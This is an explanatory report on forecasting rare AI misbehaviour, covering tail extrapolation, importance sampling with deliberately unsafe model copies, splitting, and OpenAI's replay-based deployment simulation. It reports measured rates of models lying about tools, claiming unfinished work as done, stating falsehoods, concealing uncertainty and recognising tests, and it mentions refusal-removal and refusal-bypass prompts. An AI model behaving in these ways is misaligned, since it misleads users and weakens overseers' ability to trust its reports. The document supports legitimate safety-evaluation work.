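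The errors were probably small partly because of the format. With only two options, the probability of the bad one is rarely tiny, which leaves less room for forecasting error. It was harder to forecast what share of system prompts would push the model above 50%. On that task, the line was off by a factor of about 11 and the log-normal by a factor of more than 10,000.

These results come from 2024 models on synthetic queries, and a model that picks "resist" in a quiz may act differently when it has tools. The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, a range the researchers chose so that they could check the forecasts by direct testing. They expect the line to hold for billions of queries, since the extra distance is small on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked that.

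### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on chatbot users' prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

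Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with forecasts too high about two-thirds of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain the difference. Part of the error is noise from having only a few top scores, and with ten scores this noise pushes forecasts up on average. Another part comes from bending in the tail, which can push forecasts either way. A third part appears when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and it pushes forecasts down. Queries that one model wrote from one instruction are fairly uniform compared with what real users send.

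Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 comes from a website where people share tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and that these prompts work half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about ten, and the worst query will have an elicitation probability of around 50%. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts might still forecast 1 in 60, as in the earlier table. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the others.

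Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its riskiest inputs fall on the line that the forecast extrapolates, and they block any training step that would do this by making an input riskier. In two artificial settings, a grid with traps and a game in which a model guards a password, the squared error of the forecast fell by factors of 14 to 60 on tasks outside the training set. The gains were smaller on the toxic prompts. A developer who trains this way and then offers the forecast as evidence should have somebody else choose the test prompts, because the improvement may not extend to kinds of input missing from the training.

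### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for rare events. Testers sample from an altered source in which the event is common, then weight each result to correct for the alteration.

Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 runs. Testers alter a copy of the model so that it gives the same harmful answer in one run in five. In 100 runs of the copy, they see about 20 harmful answers. The original is $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$ times as likely as the copy to give that answer, so each of the 20 counts as 0.0005 of an occurrence. The total is 0.01, and dividing by 100 runs gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Direct sampling would need about 200,000 runs to produce 20 occurrences.

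For $k$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to an output, and $h$ is 1 if the grader flags it and 0 otherwise. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the copy can produce every harmful output that the original can.

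A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original also gives a second kind of harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, and the copy gives it only once in 1,000 runs. The true rate of harmful answers is then 4 in 10,000. In 100 runs of the copy, there is a 90% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate. In the other 10% of cases, it appears at least once, and because each appearance has a weight of 0.3, the estimate rises to 31 in 10,000 or more. The errors average out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably report a rate that is too low and be unable to tell from the results.

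Language model researchers took up the technique in 2024, when Wu and Hilton of ARC, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, altered the inputs instead of the model. Their models had at most four layers, and the "behavior" was ranking one chosen token as the most likely continuation of random text, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than their alternative, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extended its tail. Wu and Hilton still saw a use for the alternative, because importance sampling has to find examples of the behavior, and that may be infeasible if a model misbehaves only when given a secret password.

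In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues (2026) also worked on the inputs, using arithmetic word problems with changeable names and numbers. They found that failures were concentrated in a small set of problems, and they estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of around 1%. Arithmetic errors are much easier to grade than sabotage, but the concentration is encouraging for directing tests at the riskiest inputs.

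Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show why it matters, they first gave 313 harmful requests, without any tricks, to five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

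To make a less safe copy, they found the direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and partly removed it while the model ran. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they also mixed the copy with the original, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

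Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around refusals. For Phi-4, one request had an estimated elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion as first worded and 1.5 in 1,000 in its riskiest rewording. The lower figure is too small to check by counting, and it may be too low because the copy missed ways in which the original would comply. But if even part of the gap is real, an estimate for one wording is a very poor guide to the rate across users, who will word the request in many different ways.

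They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. If they assigned each rewording at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the second group closely resembled one in the first, which makes the prediction much easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower rates by training the copy to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original. On simple events, such as the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of direct sampling, including training. On the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in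 95% of repetitions. That is good for events so rare, but the larger of the two models tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only events they could verify independently.

When a grader judges whether the behavior occurred, reweighting corrects for the use of an altered copy but not for the grader's errors. False flags can outweigh the real cases in the estimate, as they can in a direct count. Short runs may not reveal this problem, because the copy seldom writes the ordinary answers that the grader misjudges.

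Long outputs are another problem. An output's weight is a product with one factor per token. If the copy is 1% more likely than the original to write each token, its probability of writing a 1,000-token output is about 21,000 times the original's ($1.01^{1000}$). An agent's episode can be many times longer, and a few outputs with extreme weights may then determine most of the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

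### A path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that had its tendency to refuse removed, which gave a series of models from the unsafe one at $\alpha = 0$ to the original at $\alpha = 1$. They measured how often the intermediate models complied. Once that rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, and extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives the estimate for the original.

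For example, suppose that 10 of 100 runs comply at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 of 100 at $\alpha = 0.7$. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.2, so at $\alpha = 1$ it should be about 0.03%. If two runs had happened to comply at 0.7 instead of one, the estimate would be 0.18%, almost six times as high. Using more points makes the estimate steadier, but it still depends on small counts at the values of $\alpha$ closest to 1.

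The claim of 30 times fewer runs is about sorting requests. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model never complied with in 100 runs, and tested how well each method separated those it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never did. Their method sorted the requests better than importance sampling, and as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which requests to worry about. But a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high would sort the requests equally well, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate enough to compare with a limit. The result also comes from one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may fail elsewhere.

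### A rare event as a chain of less rare ones

If one person in ten is over a certain height, and one in ten of those is over a greater height, then one person in 100 is over the greater height. Testers can measure each share with a modest sample, as long as they can find people who are already over the first height. Engineers have long used this method to estimate failure probabilities, under names such as subset simulation and multilevel splitting.

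Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the idea in a method called RARETRAP. They studied two ways in which models waste computing power, writing extremely long answers and repeating themselves endlessly. For a target event $F$ and milder events $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_{m-1}$, each contained in the one before,

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F \mid F_{m-1})$$

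One of their runs asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens.

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers ran to 878 tokens or more.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, rejecting any change that took the answer below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts from that region. The longest tenth of the new answers reached 1,719 tokens, a level that about 1 in 100 of all prompts would exceed.
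3. Repeating the procedure raised the level to 8,118 tokens, which about 1 in 1,000 prompts would exceed.
4. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. A third of 1 in 1,000 is roughly 1 in 3,000.

The whole run took 3,700 evaluations because each new set reused 100 earlier prompts. With 3,700 ordinary samples, testers would expect to see the behavior about once, too rarely to estimate its rate.

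Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, begins with 200 samples and stops there if at least 20 show the behavior, so their advertised figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies when the behavior isn't rare. It stopped there in 16 of the 40 combinations of open-weight model, prompt source and behavior. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four configurations and found close agreement, but they make no claims about accuracy at much lower rates.

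The larger limitation is that RARETRAP's prompts look little like anything a user would type, because it turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens with the help of a small "surrogate" model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, and using a different surrogate changed the estimated rate by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are suitable for comparing two models on identical prompts, but they can't show whether a model exceeds 1 in 10,000 in real use.

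Splitting also needs a measure of how close each attempt came to the rare event. Answer length works because it rises smoothly from 878 to 20,000 tokens, but an agent either deletes the customer's database or doesn't, and it's hard to define partial progress toward deleting it. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal measure, the probability that the event will happen given the text so far, is as hard to compute as the probability the testers wanted to estimate.

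Several newer methods try to find a usable substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that needs no altered model. It works on half-written answers from the original model and spends more of its budget on those that seem likelier to end in the rare event. In such schemes, each copy of a half-written answer carries only its share of the original's weight, which keeps the total correct. For example, a beginning that stands for 1 in 100 answers, copied ten times, becomes ten beginnings that each stand for 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) moves the stepwise search into the model's activations, because small changes are hard to make in text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows from statistical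 physics and repeatedly alters outputs, guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

### What each method delivers

| Method | What it estimates | What testers need | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the top scores | The riskiest query among $n$ | Elicitation probabilities for hundreds of queries | The tail is straight and the test queries are representative |
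| Importance sampling with an altered copy | The chance of the behavior on one input | The model's weights and a good grader | The copy misbehaves in all the ways that the original does |
| Path between two models | The chance of the behavior on one input | A less safe version and both models' token scores | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line |
| Splitting over prompts | The share of a defined set of prompts that pass a severity level | Ordinary access and a graded measure of severity | The steps lead to every region where the behavior occurs |

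These estimates may not measure the quantity that the criterion limits. To turn estimates for single inputs into a rate, testers must average them over inputs from the reference distribution, which may take more computation than the method saved if many inputs are needed. Testers also can't use the probability for the riskiest query to check a limit on the overall rate. For example, a forecast that some query among a million has a 1 in 15 chance of producing the behavior doesn't show whether a model meets a limit of 5 per million episodes, though testers could compare it with a limit on worst-query risk.

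All four also have the problem that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Estimating its behavior on test inputs more efficiently does not solve this.

### Whether a forecast should count as evidence

The case for using forecasts in an alarm criterion is that no direct count of the rarest behaviors will be available before release. Forecasts also take little compute compared with millions of test runs.

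The argument against relying on these forecasts is that an error of a factor of 50 can be typical of the method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is, and both importance sampling and the fitted line can produce them.

A criterion can deal with this by giving high and low forecasts different consequences. A forecast above the limit should trigger a larger direct test, a search for the risky queries, a release to a small share of users first, or a similar step. It shouldn't force a withdrawal by itself, because about two in three forecasts on Jones and colleagues' queries were too high. A forecast below the limit shouldn't count as a pass, so the developer would still have to meet whatever direct test the criterion requires. At most, the forecast could help decide where to aim that test.

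Importance sampling also gives a skeptic more to examine than extrapolation does. It produces outputs that the original model could write, with a computed probability for each. A reviewer can read them, and if the rate isn't too low, testers can look for similar outputs from the original model. Extrapolating a line through ten scores produces only an estimated probability. A criterion could reasonably let a confirmed output trigger a stronger response than an extrapolated probability.

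Some developers will want to give low forecasts more weight, which may be acceptable for mild behaviors if the criterion adds a safety margin. They should base that margin on forecasts that have been checked against measured results. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 100,000, for each of 20 behaviors, and then scores all 100,000. If only one of the 20 forecasts was too low by more than a factor of 30, then 30 is a rough margin, and a limit of 1% on worst-query risk would require a forecast below about 0.03%. This margin applies only to that model, that kind of query and a hundredfold increase in the number of queries. Forecasting from 100,000 queries to 10 billion is a 100,000-fold increase, 100 times larger than any Jones and colleagues have tested.

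The criterion should also fix the method beforehand, including how many top scores are used to fit the line, which sentence or grader defines the behavior, and how the testers alter the copy. Otherwise a developer could try several reasonable methods and report the one with the lowest forecast. Outsiders will find this hard to check because importance sampling needs the model's weights, which companies seldom share. An outside tester would have to use methods that work through ordinary access or rely on the developer's own calculation.

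Making a less safe copy is itself risky. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because importance sampling and splitting cause many failures on purpose, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. An altered chatbot that writes harmful text into a log file does little damage, but an altered agent with tools and a way onto the internet could do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and more often than the original would. For agents, the criterion should therefore allow such copies only in an environment with no route to real systems, even though this makes the test easier for the model to recognize.

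Forecasts are probably most useful after release, when people can keep correcting them. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use to gauge how close the model is to a failure, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Using queries from actual users removes much of the doubt about whether the test set is representative. Suppose a team forecasts on Monday that the riskiest query of the month will have a 2% chance of producing the behavior. If a query has already reached 10% by Friday, the team has a reason to act before anyone has seen the behavior.

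## Forecasting rates by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it on real conversations that people had with an older one. The new model writes one reply in each conversation, and the developer counts the replies that contain misbehavior. OpenAI now does this before releases, and Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation. It estimates the average rate of misbehavior over ordinary traffic, which most alarm criteria would limit, and the developer can check the estimate after release by counting again in real traffic.

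### The procedure

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to find kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list.
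4. Freeze a grader prompt for each behavior on the list, grade the replies, and publish the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same frozen graders on the new model's real traffic and report how far off the forecasts were.

Freezing the graders keeps the forecast and the outcome comparable. The replay covers only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model, so a habit the new model develops over many turns may not show up. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

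They tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

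The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that each behavior will stay at the previous model's rate. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, which is available for nine kinds of disallowed content. For each kind, they fitted a line relating the test scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line fitted to only three points is imprecise, so this forecast isn't hard to beat.

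### How close the forecasts came

The table gives half of the 20 behaviors, in occurrences per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
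| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

These rates are based on what the graders flagged, so they include the graders' mistakes, but they are still a useful baseline for setting a limit. Five of the 20 behaviors would already exceed a limit of 100 per 100,000 replies. At 100 million replies a day, GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly 207,000 times.

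Lying about tools was also the behavior the simulation forecast most accurately. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. Assuming no change would have underestimated it by more than a factor of three.

In the result OpenAI publicizes most, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a disallowed-content behavior would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These are the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between one model and the next, and nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, one from each change of model. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism part of Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Without extremism,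 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still does better, but ten cases are too few to tell by how much.

Over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation between the logarithms of the two rates was 0.91. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome, though, because common misbehaviors tend to stay more common than rare ones. For the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviors alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

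The main preregistered test compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts that assume nothing changes, scoring each by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better ($p = 0.66$).

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and the no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 on those 11 behaviors.

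A developer has only the forecast to act on, so it is more useful to ask how often a forecast of a large change came true. For eight behaviors, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of these moved in the forecast direction and three, including harassment, moved the other way. The harassment forecast of 36.5 looks like a large fall from GPT-5.2's observed 56.0, but simulating GPT-5.2 as well gave 37.6. The simulation underestimated the rate for both models. Comparing two simulated rates cancels this kind of bias and makes the forecast direction more reliable. It doesn't help with a criterion that sets an absolute limit, because the simulated rate itself then has to be accurate.

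OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases and says that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking, which means passing off browser arithmetic as a web search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

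Chance can't explain a miss this large. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 replies means about three occurrences, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages then came from the right traffic, any large remaining gap between the replay and reality had to come from the environment in which the model ran. This gap made up most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replays ran on different sampling software from the live product. They say they have fixed this, but only forecasts for later models will show whether the fix was enough.

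The replays may also contain fewer unexpected failures than real use. After Williams and colleagues announced the method on a forum, a reader asked what makes a model remark that it is being tested. One answer was that tools return errors or files change unexpectedly, and that this probably explains why such remarks were rarer in the replays (0.007% of samples) than in real traffic (0.018%). The paper notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. If the replays do contain fewer failures, they will also contain less of the misbehavior that failures provoke, and the forecasts will be too low. That would fit the pattern for GPT-5.4, but this is a conjecture.

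The miss shows that an alarm criterion can't rely on a safety margin alone. Nineteen of the 20 forecasts were either not too low or too low by a factor of at most 3.5, so a developer might reasonably require every forecast to be no more than a quarter of the limit, or 5 per 100,000 if the limit is 20. Calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7, would have passed easily and then exceeded the limit in use. Developers therefore have to apply the criterion again to the count after release, whatever the forecast was.

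### The preregistration as a precommitment

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and tests before they see the results. Setting an alarm criterion is a similar commitment, so the history of preregistration is a good example of how well people keep such commitments in practice.

Williams and colleagues filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. On April 20, after the release, they filed new forecasts from an improved, more realistic pipeline. They kept the list of behaviors, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the tests. They also say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. After looking, they found two mistakes and corrected them. The paper reports all three versions:

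| Version | Better than "no change" | $p$ | Better than Challenging Prompts | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The second hypothesis, that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts, was tested on only nine behaviors. The test flips the signs of the nine score differences in every possible way, which gives $2^9 = 512$ arrangements. The $p$-value is the share of arrangements that favor the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one. That share was 3 of 512 in April and 24 of 512 after the corrections. At 26 of 512, the result would have missed the usual 5% cut-off.

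One mistake was in the code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it made that rival forecast stronger. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts (the first row of the earlier table), which the researchers had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With 74 as the old rate, a forecast of no change was far off the observed 322.3, and the simulation's 127.2 was closer. With the correct rate, the forecast of no change is much closer than the simulation's. Recomputing the scores shows that this one entry accounts for almost all of the change in the first hypothesis's result between April and the final version.

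The researchers handled the corrections well. Both corrections counted against their own method, they published the earlier results, and they say that the final result for the second hypothesis shouldn't be called confirmatory. But the history also shows how much can change after a commitment that looks fixed. The April forecasts came 25 days after the measurement window closed, when the traffic data already existed, so outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at it. An alarm criterion could avoid this by having a third party hold the outcome data until the developer has filed its final forecasts.

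A release decision also can't use forecasts made after the release. Only the March 6 version was available in time, and it didn't beat Challenging Prompts by the usual standard. If a criterion relies on forecasts, it should use the version on file when the decision is made. Later improvements can apply to the next model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated March 5, published early forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower, because the forecasts left out the other safety measures that surround the model in the product. Ten of the 11 real rates turned out higher:

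| Behavior | Forecast in the system card, per 100,000 | Observed, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 46.6 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 47.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 9.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 |

Part of the gap may come from changes in how OpenAI measured the rates. For GPT-5.2, the card gives a rate of 59.5 for sexual content, while the later paper gives 88.7. Even so, the result is a reason not to pass a model on the assumption that its real rate must be lower than its test rate.

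The card says OpenAI would have investigated further if the forecasts had shown "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories, but it doesn't say how much deterioration would have been substantial. Although OpenAI committed to numerical forecasts in advance, it didn't commit to a number that would trigger a response.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agent runs are harder to replay. A single run may include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and these have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

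Williams and colleagues solved this by having a second language model play the part of the tools. When the new model runs a command, the second model writes the output that the command would have produced. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 as both the old model and the tool simulator. The simulator got four kinds of help:

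- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands that needed no outside access
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, about what guessing would give.

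That is a strong result for a hard problem, but it shows only that one judge can't tell the difference. A stronger model might, and the model under test could be one. The original run, which is the most useful help, may also fail when it matters most. The researchers acknowledge that it is a poorer guide when the new model takes a very different path, and a new kind of misbehavior, such as breaking into a system that the old model left alone, is likely to involve such a path.

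A more direct check is to compare the simulated misbehavior rates with the real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, OpenAI found that the rates matched "just about, within error bars". The simulation forecast more misalignment from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 in most categories. A full test of the method would compare those forecasts with how GPT-5.5 behaved when employees used it.

### What outsiders can do without the logs

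Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations behind these forecasts are private, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in OpenAI's own traffic.

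The estimates matched the real rates better than the age of the data would suggest, with a correlation of 0.65 and 95% of estimates within a factor of 11. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the prompts predate that behavior. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. Replaying WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

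A factor of 11 is large for a criterion with a fixed limit. To be reasonably confident that a model's rate is below 10 per 100,000, an outsider would need an estimate below about 0.9 per 100,000, which means finding no occurrences in a sample of 100,000 conversations. Higher limits are easier to test. An outsider who found 1,500 occurrences in a sample of that size would have good grounds for saying that the real rate is above 100 per 100,000.

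Outsiders also usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew much more, about threefold, probably because it's hard to tell whether a model is hiding doubts without knowing whether it had any.

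The bigger weakness is in forecasting agents' behavior. Errors for six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. To check a limit on agents' behavior, an outsider would need a public collection of agents' runs that includes the tools.

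Public conversations are better suited to comparing companies, because companies don't share their logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This could mean that everyday misbehavior predicts more serious misbehavior, or that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll consider the second reading more cautious. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI model gave almost the same ranking. A ranking can't show whether even the best model's rate of misbehavior is under a limit.

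### The floor, and how OpenAI has used the method since

OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages.

Larger samples let testers detect rarer failures, and generating them takes computation rather than people's time. But a sample of one million would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and testers would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, much as in importance sampling. Neither approach helps if the failure depends on a tool or ability that the old model didn't have.

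OpenAI now uses this method regularly in its releases. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations, and the card also covers replays of coding agents' internal work. The GPT-5.6 system card has separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use. Repeating the exercise is valuable because each release adds more forecasts that OpenAI can check and use to set the margin for the next.

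Press coverage has been less careful than the paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists among its key points that the simulation was right about error trends 92% of the time, and explains only later that this applies to behaviors whose rates shifted significantly. The researchers' own forum post presents the figure as part of the GPT-5.4 study, although GPT-5.4 supplied only four of the 13 cases. A reader of either could easily conclude that the method predicts GPT-5.4's misbehavior with 92% accuracy. For a criterion that limits a rate, the size of the forecast errors is more relevant than whether the trend was right. Half of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5, and one was off by a factor of 21.
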